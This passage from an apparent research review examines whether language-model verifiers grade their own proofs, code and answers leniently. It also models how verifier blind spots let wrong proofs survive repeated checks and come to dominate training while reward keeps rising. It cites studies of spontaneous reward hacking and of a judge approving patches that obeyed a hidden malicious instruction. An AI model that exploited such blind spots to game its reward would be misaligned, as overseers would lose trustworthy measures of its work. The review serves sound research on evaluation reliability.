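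### Do verifiers favour proofs from their own family?

Gonzalez and colleagues are the only team of the three to estimate a family effect directly. They fitted a regression in which the grade that judge j gives to proof p is a sum:

sₚⱼ = βhₚ + bⱼ + uₚ + φ[same family] + eₚⱼ

This formula adds the experts' grade hₚ to the additive formula of the crossed experiments and keeps the same judge effect and noise term. The term uₚ accounts for whatever makes one proof look better or worse to every judge. The coefficient φ is the extra grade, on a 0-to-1 scale, that a judge gives to proofs from its own family.

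| Family | Judge | Writer | Extra grade φ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.0332 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.0024 | 0.65 |
| GPT | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro, perhaps also o3-deep-research | −0.0086 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | −0.0141 | 0.009 |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe all four effects as negligible compared with the inflation they measured elsewhere, such as Llama 4 Maverick's overgrading of combinatorics proofs by 0.36. That is a fair account of what drives the judges' errors overall.

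The judge and writer columns, however, are our reading of the study's two lists of models, and they change what the result means. Gemini 3.0 Pro appears to be the only model on both lists. The other three terms compare different models from one developer, so they test whether relatives favour each other and cannot test what happens when the same weights write and grade. The one term that does involve the same weights is the only positive one, and the largest. (A complication is that Gonzalez and colleagues quote one grading comment under the name of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they list only as a writer. If that model did some of the grading, the Claude term partly involves the same weights too.)

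The Gemini result could come from sharper judging instead of favouritism. The formula uses a single slope β for every judge, although some judges separate good proofs from bad ones more sharply than others do. A sharper judge will grade the best writer's proofs above the fitted line, whichever model wrote them. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best writer in the study, with an average expert grade of 0.91 and a pass rate of 86.4%, and it agreed with the experts better than most judges did. Giving each judge its own slope would test this explanation.

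### Are a model's own errors harder for it to catch?

Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers on solutions from all three models, a small crossed design. The table gives each verifier's rates over all 1,860 steps, then the models whose wrong steps it caught least and most often.

| Verifier | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Caught least often | Caught most often |
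|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | Gemini's | Claude's |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | Its own | Claude's |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | The two stronger models' | Its own |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble detecting its own errors. Pandit and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models struggle to correct their own mistakes, and conclude that GPT-5 is more reliable at critiquing its own work. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble detecting Gemini's errors. Much of Gemini's difficulty may therefore come from its mistakes being hard to detect, which is part of the writer effect in a crossed analysis.

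Claude Sonnet 4 shows the reverse pattern for the same reason. It caught its own errors more often than the other models' errors because its errors were the easiest for every model to catch. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. These orderings don't show whether an own-error effect would remain after the usual adjustments for writer and verifier. Even the full rates would be weak evidence, because three models are too few for the permutation test.

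The step labels count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, so a verifier that misses one early error may also pass five or six wrong steps that follow from it. A writer whose mistakes come early in long solutions would then seem much harder to check than one whose mistakes come at the end.

The clearest difference in how verifiers graded their own work and others' work was on correct steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps it had written but only 85.1% of those GPT-5 had written. GPT-5 also passed more of its own correct steps, though its rates varied less between writers. A model may find its own way of arguing easier to follow. These extra passes count as self-favouring in any comparison of average grades, even though they are all correct.

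Pandit and colleagues also had each model grade only its own solutions. They compared the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share on which its verdict agreed with the annotators. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a weak test, because a verifier that passes every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares are equal. A higher second share means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

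Another approach is to compare the kinds of errors a model makes with the kinds it overlooks. Kong and colleagues did this for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, sorting errors into four kinds. Strategy errors mean pursuing the wrong goal or misreading the problem. Assumption errors are unsupported premises or misapplied theorems. Reasoning errors include logical leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations. Structural errors are incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps.

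| Kind of error | GPT-5.5: in its own failed proofs | GPT-5.5: in wrong proofs it passed | Intern: in its own failed proofs | Intern: in wrong proofs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 43.6% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 13.5% |
| Assumption | 12.8% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning | 27.7% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 60.6% |
| Structural | 2.1% | 22.3% | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
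| Number of proofs | 94 | 112 | 177 | 251 |

This appears to be evidence against shared blind spots, at least for GPT-5.5. Its most common failure as a generator is a wrong strategy, but wrong strategies make up only a tenth of the errors it misses as a verifier. It rarely leaves its own proofs incomplete, yet it often accepts incomplete proofs as a verifier. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that can avoid an error cannot necessarily detect it.

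The table doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Its two halves come from different problem sets, and the wrong proofs that the verifiers passed were not specifically ones they had written. The shares also depend on how common each kind of error is among the 888 proofs. If two thirds of the wrong proofs contain a reasoning error, a verifier that misses every kind equally often would have much the same column as GPT-5.5. The columns of missed errors for GPT-5.5 and Intern are very similar, although Intern missed more than twice as many, which suggests that the mix of errors in the test set explains much of the pattern. The categories are also broad, so two reasoning errors can have nothing in common, whereas a blind spot may be as narrow as one false lemma.

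The benchmark also involves some self-grading. Kong and colleagues graded the generators' proofs with an automatic verifier trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the models under test. Expert annotations guided the training, and the verifier did much better than Intern on proofs it had not seen. But if it still missed some kinds of errors that Intern misses, it marked some of Intern's wrong proofs as correct, and the table omits their errors.

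Kong and colleagues compare proof writing and verification on 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, with 91 proofs to verify. Across the eleven models, better proof writers tended to reject more incorrect proofs for the right reasons (rank correlation 0.78) but pass fewer correct ones (−0.49). The overall verification score was only weakly correlated with writing skill (0.21). GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was the best writer, solving 62% of the problems, but it passed only 53% of the correct proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% and passed 96% of the correct proofs, but it caught fewer of the incorrect ones.

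This comparison is between models, so it does not test whether a model accepts wrong proofs of problems it cannot solve itself, which is where a shared blind spot would appear.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Outside proofs, when a task has a checkable answer, researchers can tell whether a judge that prefers its own answer is right to do so. Żatuchin reviews two studies that do this. According to him, Chen, Wei and colleagues found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) that strong judges' self-preference on verifiable tasks is mostly warranted, because their own answers are right.

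Warranted self-preference can be large. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its rival answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 42% of the questions, and in 86% of those cases it is the stronger model. A perfect judge that ignored authorship would therefore pick the stronger model's answer in 86% of those cases.

In the other study, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault used a deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same text, to decide which outputs were valid. According to Żatuchin, they found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, but could not exclude effects under 13 points. A study of that size could miss the ten-point own-error effect in the first section's invented table.

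The strongest evidence for an own-error effect comes from Jin and colleagues, who studied medical images, not proofs. They took questions about scans and tissue samples from five public datasets and gave them to six open models that read both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. When a model checked its own answers in a fresh context, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

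In the crossed test, every model judged wrong answers from all six models, with the same prompt and the author hidden. A regression with the adjustments described in the first section then compared the odds that a model accepts its own wrong answers (the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting) with the odds that it accepts other models' wrong answers. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that authorship makes no difference. The six ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all clearly above 1. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of comparable wrong answers from other models would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

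The models were not told who had written an answer, so favouritism could explain this only if they recognised their own work. Jin and colleagues found a simpler cause for much of it. When they hid the wrong answer and asked the same model the question again, it made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. A model that checks an answer by working out its own tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

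This mechanism is probably stronger for short answers than for proofs. An answer such as "left lung" gives a verifier little to examine except the image, so checking it is close to answering the question again. A proof sets out its steps, and a verifier can find a gap in one of them without being able to solve the problem. The mechanism still applies to the false beliefs and misreadings described in the first section. The six models are also small by current standards, most with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the odds ratios may not hold for the verifiers in the earlier tables.

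The false accepts mattered when Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answers over five rounds, guided by its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and the model had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. They then replaced the plain check with MirageCheck, in which the same model first works out what visual detail would distinguish the answer from a rival answer, then looks for that detail without seeing either one. The share of initially wrong answers that passed the check at some point in the five rounds fell from 88% to 43%. Accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so the better check mostly kept revision from doing harm.

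### How an average can hide an own-error effect

Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no family effect on proofs, while Jin and colleagues found a large own-error effect on medical questions. The studies differ in subject matter, models, and what they measured. The proof study averaged the extra grade over all proofs, most of which were right, while the medical study looked only at wrong answers.

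In a hypothetical example, a verifier grades 100 of its own proofs and 100 by another model, with 80 right proofs in each set. The two sets are equally hard for other verifiers. The verifier gives every right proof a 1. The wrong proofs are all near misses, and it gives each one either 0.9 (a pass) or 0.75 (a fail).

| | Its own proofs | The other model's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs | 80, all graded 1 | 80, all graded 1 |
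| Wrong proofs passed at 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Wrong proofs failed at 0.75 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False-accept rate | 60% | 30% |
| Average grade over all 100 | 0.968 | 0.959 |

The verifier is twice as likely to pass a wrong proof when it wrote the proof itself, but the average grades differ by 0.009. Gonzalez and colleagues would be right to call a coefficient that small negligible in a study of overall grading accuracy.

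Two things shrink the effect. The first is the share of right proofs. If q is that share, R the extra pass rate a verifier gives its own right proofs, and W the own-error effect, then

difference in overall pass rate = qR + (1 − q)W

Here q is 0.8, R is 0 and W is 30 points, so the pass rates differ by 6 points. The second is the grading scale. Moving a proof from fail to pass adds only 0.15 to its grade, so a 6-point difference in pass rates changes the average grade by 0.009.

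The two terms can also cancel. If the verifier gave four of its own 80 right proofs a 0.75 instead of a 1, its average grade for its own work would drop to 0.958, just below the 0.959 for the other model's work. A regression on grades would then find a tiny penalty for its own work, even though the false-accept rates would still be 60% and 30%. R can also be positive without any bias. In Pandit and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra passes for its own right steps would raise R, although those passes are correct.

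Average grades also change for reasons other than false accepts. Some submissions contained only the problem and an error message because the writer model had failed to respond. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these 0.25 or 0.5, where the experts gave 0. This raises the average but changes no verdict, since neither 0.25 nor 0.5 is a pass.

The same arithmetic gives different results across the four family terms. Experts failed only 13.6% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, or about 37. If its whole bonus of 0.0332 went to those proofs, they would have received about 0.24 extra on average, which is more than the distance from 0.75 to 0.9. That is an extreme case, and the bonus may equally have gone to correct proofs, where it would do no harm.

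For Claude, the p-value implies a 95% interval for φ of about −0.013 to +0.008. About a third of the proofs across all five writers were wrong. With that share, and with each extra false accept counting for 0.15, the upper end of the interval would allow about 16 more false accepts per 100 wrong proofs. The upper end for the GPT term is about zero, so GPT-5.2 Pro could be passing more of its relatives' wrong proofs only if it also marked down their right ones. The averaging explains how the two findings can both be true, but the regression is still not evidence for an own-error effect.

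The mix of correct and incorrect proofs can be very different during training. On a hard problem, q might be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the same 30-point own-error effect would then raise the pass rate of the generator's proofs by 27 points instead of 6. The average bias on problems that models mostly solve is therefore a poor guide to the bias on problems that training is meant to teach models to solve.

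Gonzalez and colleagues have published their proofs and grades, so anyone could repeat the regression on the failed proofs alone, with the grader's pass or fail verdict as the outcome. Only Gemini 3.0 Pro both wrote and graded proofs, and it wrote about 37 of the failed ones. If it passes about 40% of these, that rate alone is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, so the reanalysis could detect a doubling of the false-accept rate but not a ten-point increase.

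## Experiments that vary what the grader shares with the writer

When researchers compare a model's grades for its own proofs with its grades for other models' proofs, both the author and the text change. Some researchers keep the text fixed instead. They show a model the same answer as its own work and as someone else's, or in the conversation that produced it and in a fresh one. If the model catches an error in only one of these settings, it can detect the error, but something in the other setting prevented it. If it misses the error in every setting, the model itself is probably the cause.

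### Rating the same code with and without signs of authorship

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) used these marks to make a text look like the judge's own work without telling the judge that it was. In their code experiment, models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software bugs and then rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The software's own tests determined whether each patch worked.

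Each patch appeared in three settings. In the baseline, it was in a user's message in a new conversation, with no sign of who had written it. In the previous-turn setting, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline (a fresh conversation), 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting (straight after writing the patch). The ratings of broken patches rose much more than those of working ones, perhaps because working patches were already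 near the top of the scale.

Patches written by another model did not get the same benefit. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier replies. This comparison changes the judge as well as the writer, but a larger grid of writers and judges showed the same pattern.

| | Patch in a user's message, no sign of its author | Patch in the judge's own turn |
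|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | Little sign of extra leniency | Ratings rise, mostly for broken patches |
| Another model wrote it | The point of comparison | Ratings rise little or not at all |

Telling the judge who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a user's message as the judge's own work, as another model's work, or with no author named. Each judge's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other.

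The usual training loop, in which a verifier reads each proof in a fresh prompt, corresponds to the upper left cell of the table. The result there is reassuring but not conclusive, because it compares average ratings, which can hide an own-error effect. The medical-image models of Jin and colleagues showed such an effect even when the author was hidden.

The effect is less consistent outside code. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work, covers ten models and 4,500 samples of ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After the experimenters forced a model to click a phishing link, it rated the click as 20% less risky than when it judged the same act in isolation. The abstract describes the bias as robust across domains. But when Khullar and colleagues gave ten models essays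 that the models had not written, seven rated the essays as more harmful when the conversation attributed the essays to the model doing the rating. Across all ten models, this attribution raised harm ratings by about half a point on average. Gemma 3 27B had the largest increase (2.42 points), and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest decrease (0.74).

The bias can still affect decisions. In one setting, a judge was five times more likely to approve a patch in which the model had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating code for security risks did not consistently reduce the bias.

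### Correcting a user's error but not one's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes a similar comparison by inserting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. In the simplest example, the error is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrects the claim when it comes from the user, but ends its turn without comment when the claim is in its own reply.

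Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models that do not reason at length before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4%.

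Tsui's "blind spot" measure deliberately leaves out the blind spots that a generator and verifier share. By definition, a model that never recovers from errors, whether its own or someone else's, has a blind spot of zero.

Tsui found several ways to shrink the gap:

- Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.
- Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, most with errors and corrections in them, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.
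- Two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on some 600,000 reasoning examples had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the models they came from.

Tsui attributes the gap to training data. In the ordinary training sets he checked, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples from reasoning models contained 30 to 170 such words. Models that reason at length had a small or negative blind spot.

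But a model can close the gap and still fail to catch the errors. After its extra training, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of only 21% on the hardest set, but it reached the right answer in just 23% of cases after its own error and 30% after the user's.

Planted errors also overstate how much the gap matters for a model's own mistakes. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as outside input. Even then, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they knew enough to catch, since a model may have the knowledge and still fail. A verifier may do better because it only has to reject a wrong proof, not find the right answer.

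Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the role label matters most and that "Wait" is incidental, because a model does not treat its own reasoning as a separate object it can address. A single chosen example in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) fits this account. Qwen3-4B was stuck rechecking a wrong line of reasoning, and an instruction inserted into that reasoning did not help, but the same instruction in a new user turn led to the right answer.

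Tsui's measurements suggest that the role label is only part of the explanation. In two small models, he found a direction in the internal activity that separates user errors from the model's own, and shifting that activity along it made self-correction more likely. Adding "Wait" also led the models to correct many more errors, but it barely shifted their activity along that direction. He concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms are involved.

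In proof grading, the closest case to this experiment is a single response that contains both a proof and an assessment of it. The model was not asked to check anything, so this is not quite a grading experiment. A model that writes "3" and ends its turn without correcting it might still answer correctly if asked whether 3 is right.

### When writer and judge share a conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on shared context in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They asked GPT-3.5, and separately GPT-4, to act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. They started from 23 human-written essays and recruited 23 people to score the results, with three people per essay.

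With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores ended lower. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues also collected scores from an "offline" judge, the same model with no access to the earlier conversation. For GPT-3.5, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

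A further experiment varied whether the writer and the grader could each see one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the grader's and humans' judgments appeared when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger at three rounds than at one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This is doubtful as a full explanation because their offline judge had the same weights and did not inflate its scores. They also did not test a judge from a different model. The result for unequal contexts is hard to interpret too. A judge that sees one earlier round has the same amount of history whether the author sees one or three, so any change in the gap must come through the essays the author writes. Some of that change may be due to chance, since each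 setting had only 23 starting essays.

Later work has separated the effect of having written an answer from the effect of seeing it in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let them reconsider after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the experimenters hid its first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. When they credited the first answer to another model, the two rates were similar (31.3% and 33.2%).

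Gemma did not simply copy the answer it saw. In a separate test with trivial questions, the experimenters replaced its first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time. The label's effect seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that naming the author hardly matters. A label may matter more when the judge only chooses between two numbers and has no code to inspect.

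Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, varied whether a judge could see the reasoning behind an answer. In one experiment, three Qwen3 models judged their own answers to factual questions in three settings. Tu and colleagues report the wrong answers that the judge accepted as a share of all answers. Dividing that by the share of answers that were wrong gives these false-accept rates.

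| Qwen3 model | Outside judge, answer only | Outside judge, answer and reasoning | Straight after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| 14B | 46% | 58% | 60% |
| 32B | 77% | 74% | 68% |

For the two smaller models, seeing the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the extra leniency. Judging straight after answering adds at most two points compared with an outside judge that sees the same reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model was lenient in every condition, and slightly less so towards an answer it had just given. There is little sign in any of the three models that having written the answer in itself makes a judge more lenient.

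Seeing the writer's reasoning affected stronger judges differently. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Qwen3-8B's factual answers, it passed 29% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 8% with it. But it also failed 44% of the right answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 9%, so part of the improvement came from being stricter overall. Qwen3-8B also answered 500 school mathematics problems and got 30 wrong. When it judged those 30 answers itself, it passed 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 9 without it and 11 with it. The judges had to give their verdicts without working through the answers first, which probably made them easier to persuade than a verifier that works through a proof before grading it.

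The most direct test of reviewing in a fresh session found only a modest benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only when a reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

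The first version of Song's study claimed larger advantages for the fresh session. He withdrew some of those claims after finding that he could not verify the records of one run, and the reviews survive only as transcriptions, so the evidence is weak. Even the fresh session found only about 27% of the planted errors. None of the planted errors were ones that Claude would naturally have made, so the experiment cannot test for shared blind spots.

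### What a fresh conversation can and cannot cure

Grading in a fresh conversation adds little overhead, and the results on code suggest that it helps most when a model would otherwise write and assess its work in one response. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator, for example, tends to rate its own proofs as correct in that setting.

In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, a judge could see an answer without the reasoning that made it persuasive. But a proof consists of its reasoning, so a verifier in a fresh conversation still reads the whole argument for the conclusion. It misses only the false starts and private explanations that never reached the final text.

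A model that grades from a fresh prompt still has the same weights, and so the same gaps in its knowledge. Gonzalez and colleagues' judges already graded from fresh prompts and still passed many wrong proofs, so more separation of that kind would not have helped.

More accurate judges may also be prone to self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurate when favouring its own answer was a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 tended to keep to its own wrong reasoning even when shown a better alternative.

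Very little of this evidence concerns proofs. The self-attribution results come from code, essays and computer tasks, and Tsui's results come from problems with a known final answer. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model still missed subtle flaws in its own proofs when it wrote and judged them in separate calls, but this was observed during development, not in a controlled comparison.

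*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three ordinary verification methods and a more structured one on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid, running each method three times. The ordinary methods accepted some of the same invalid proofs in every trial, so repeating the check did not expose those errors. The structured method, which checks individual steps and confirms each suspected flaw, found the fatal error in all ten. With so few proofs, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but a different method of checking did find errors that repetition missed.

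## Theory: what shared errors do to repeated checking and to training

Running a check several times is a common way to make a verifier stricter. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if all eight passes of their verifier accept it. Repetition removes nearly all the wrong proofs if the verifier's mistakes are random, but errors that the verifier consistently overlooks get through every pass. Training works in much the same way, with each round of updates acting like another check.

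### How far repeated checks can help

As an invented example, suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs and 300 of them are right. A single check passes a right proof 95% of the time and a wrong proof 30% of the time on average. It accepts 285 right proofs and 210 wrong ones, so 42% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

Suppose the grader now runs eight checks and accepts only the proofs that pass all of them. If every wrong proof has the same 30% chance of passing each check, and the checks err independently, a wrong proof passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. The grader then accepts about 199 right proofs and almost certainly no wrong ones.

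But some wrong proofs are harder to catch than others. Han models this by giving each wrong proof its own acceptance probability a, the chance that a single check passes it. The verdicts on any one proof are still independent, so k checks all pass it with probability aᵏ. The share of wrong proofs that pass all k checks is then E[aᵏ], the average of aᵏ over the generator's wrong proofs.

As k grows, aᵏ shrinks towards zero if a is below 1 and stays at 1 if a is 1. E[aᵏ] therefore falls as the checks remove the proofs they can catch, then levels off at the share of wrong proofs with a = 1.

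In the example, suppose that a tenth of the 700 wrong proofs always pass and that the other 630 pass each check with probability 2/9. The average pass rate is still 30%, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. Running one check per proof cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one, but repeated checks give very different results.

| Checks | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted if all are alike | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | Wrong proofs accepted if a tenth always pass | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
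|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 210 | 42% | 210 | 42% |
| 2 | 271 | 63 | 19% | 101 | 27% |
| 4 | 244 | 6 | 2% | 72 | 23% |
| 8 | 199 | 0.05 | 0.02% | 70 | 26% |
| 16 | 132 | 0 | 0% | 70 | 35% |

With the blind spot, eight checks leave 70 wrong proofs among 269 accepted and do slightly worse than four. Han traces this to a survivorship effect: each check removes the wrong proofs that are easiest to catch, so the next check faces a harder group. The fourth check passes 93% of the wrong proofs that survived the first three, slightly below the 95% rate for right proofs. The fifth passes 98% of the remaining wrong proofs. From then on, each check removes a larger fraction of the right proofs than of the wrong ones.

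If the verifier never rejects a correct proof, more checks never make accepted proofs less likely to be right, but their benefit is limited. The odds that an accepted proof is right equal the original odds divided by E[aᵏ]. Here the original odds are 3 to 7 and E[aᵏ] cannot fall below 0.1, so the odds cannot rise above 30 to 7, a probability of about 81%, however many checks the verifier runs.

False rejects can increase the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, even if the system keeps writing new proofs until one passes. The new proofs contain the same mixture of kinds as the old ones. In the table, the wrong share rises from 23% to 35% between four and sixteen checks only because right proofs keep failing. Han argues that false rejects only add time in such a system, but his formula for the share of right answers among accepted ones includes the pass rate of right answers.

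Repeated checking can help little even when the verifier sometimes catches an error. A wrong proof with a = 0.99 has a 92% chance of passing eight checks and about a 50% chance of passing 69. Han proves that if the values of a are spread smoothly up to 1, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only as a power of k. With independent checks on equally hard errors, it falls exponentially. In one of his calculations, half of the answers are right, the verifier never rejects a right answer, and a averages 0.3. Five checks leave 4.7% of the accepted answers wrong, compared with 0.2% under the independent formula. Ten checks leave 1.8% wrong, about 3,000 times the share under that formula.

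In another calculation, the pass rate of correct answers also varies from answer to answer, averaging 0.67. The share of accepted answers that are correct then peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

To measure the problem for a real verifier, Han uses the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = (E[a²] − E[a]²) / (E[a](1 − E[a]))

This is 0 when all wrong proofs are equally hard to catch and 1 when the verifier either always passes or always fails each one. In the example above it is 0.26. Two checks on each wrong proof are enough to estimate it, because E[a²] is the share of wrong proofs that pass both. Of the 700 wrong proofs, 101 pass twice, compared with 63 if all were equally hard to catch.

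The ceiling is much harder to measure than ρ. Han simulated one verifier that always passes a tenth of the wrong answers and another that passes the same tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings are 91% and 100%, but the two data sets look almost the same with five verdicts per answer and differ clearly only with more, such as fifty.

The theorems hold if a single number, a, describes how a verifier treats each answer and if its verdicts are otherwise independent. These conditions suit repeated runs of one model but not a group of verifiers from different developers, because one may reliably catch an error that another always misses. Han tested his estimates only on synthetic data and described measurements on a real generator and verifier as still in progress.

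### Training as repeated checking

A simple model of training uses the same numbers. Each round, it multiplies the share of each kind of proof by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Kinds with above-average pass rates become more common, and those below average become rarer. Biologists use this rule, called replicator dynamics, to describe natural selection. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a related rule from GRPO, the training method described in the first section.

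At the start, 30% of the proofs are right, 63% are wrong proofs that pass with probability 2/9, and 7% are wrong proofs that always pass. The verifier checks each proof once per round.

| Round | Right | Wrong, usually caught | Wrong, always passed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 63% | 7% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.96 |
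| 29 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 |

The share of correct proofs peaks at round 4 and drops below half by round 29, while the average reward keeps rising towards 1, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

After n rounds of training, the share of correct proofs equals the share among proofs that pass n checks, because both calculations multiply the same numbers n times. The best number of rounds is therefore the same as the best number of checks, which is four.

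Stricter checking can therefore make this drift faster. Suppose the verifier runs eight checks in every round and rewards only proofs that pass them all. Correct proofs now earn a reward 66% of the time, while proofs in the blind spot still always earn one. The share of correct proofs after one round is 74%, higher than with a single check, but it drops below half by round 4 instead of round 29.

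The late decline depends on two assumptions, that the verifier stays fixed while the generator changes and that the verifier rejects some right proofs. If it accepted every right proof, right proofs and wrong proofs in the blind spot would earn the same reward. Their ratio would stay at 30 to 7, and the share of right proofs would settle at 81%, the same ceiling as for repeated checks.

The model also assumes that each kind of proof keeps its pass rate and that no new kinds appear. Its rounds don't correspond to a known number of training steps. But the effect of false rejects doesn't necessarily fade as the average reward approaches 1. The version of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 proofs pass, the rejected one scores 3.9 standard deviations below the average, so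 a single false reject can push the generator strongly away from a correct proof.

### When errors only slow training down

Rad and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion, because they assume that every wrong response to a prompt has the same chance of passing. Let J be the pass rate of right responses minus the false-accept rate. If p is the probability that the generator writes a wrong response, their idealised version of GRPO changes it at the rate

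dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out, and verifier errors affect only how long this takes. If J is below zero, wrong responses take over. The equation also gives no change at p = 1, so the generator learns nothing on a problem for which it never writes a right proof.

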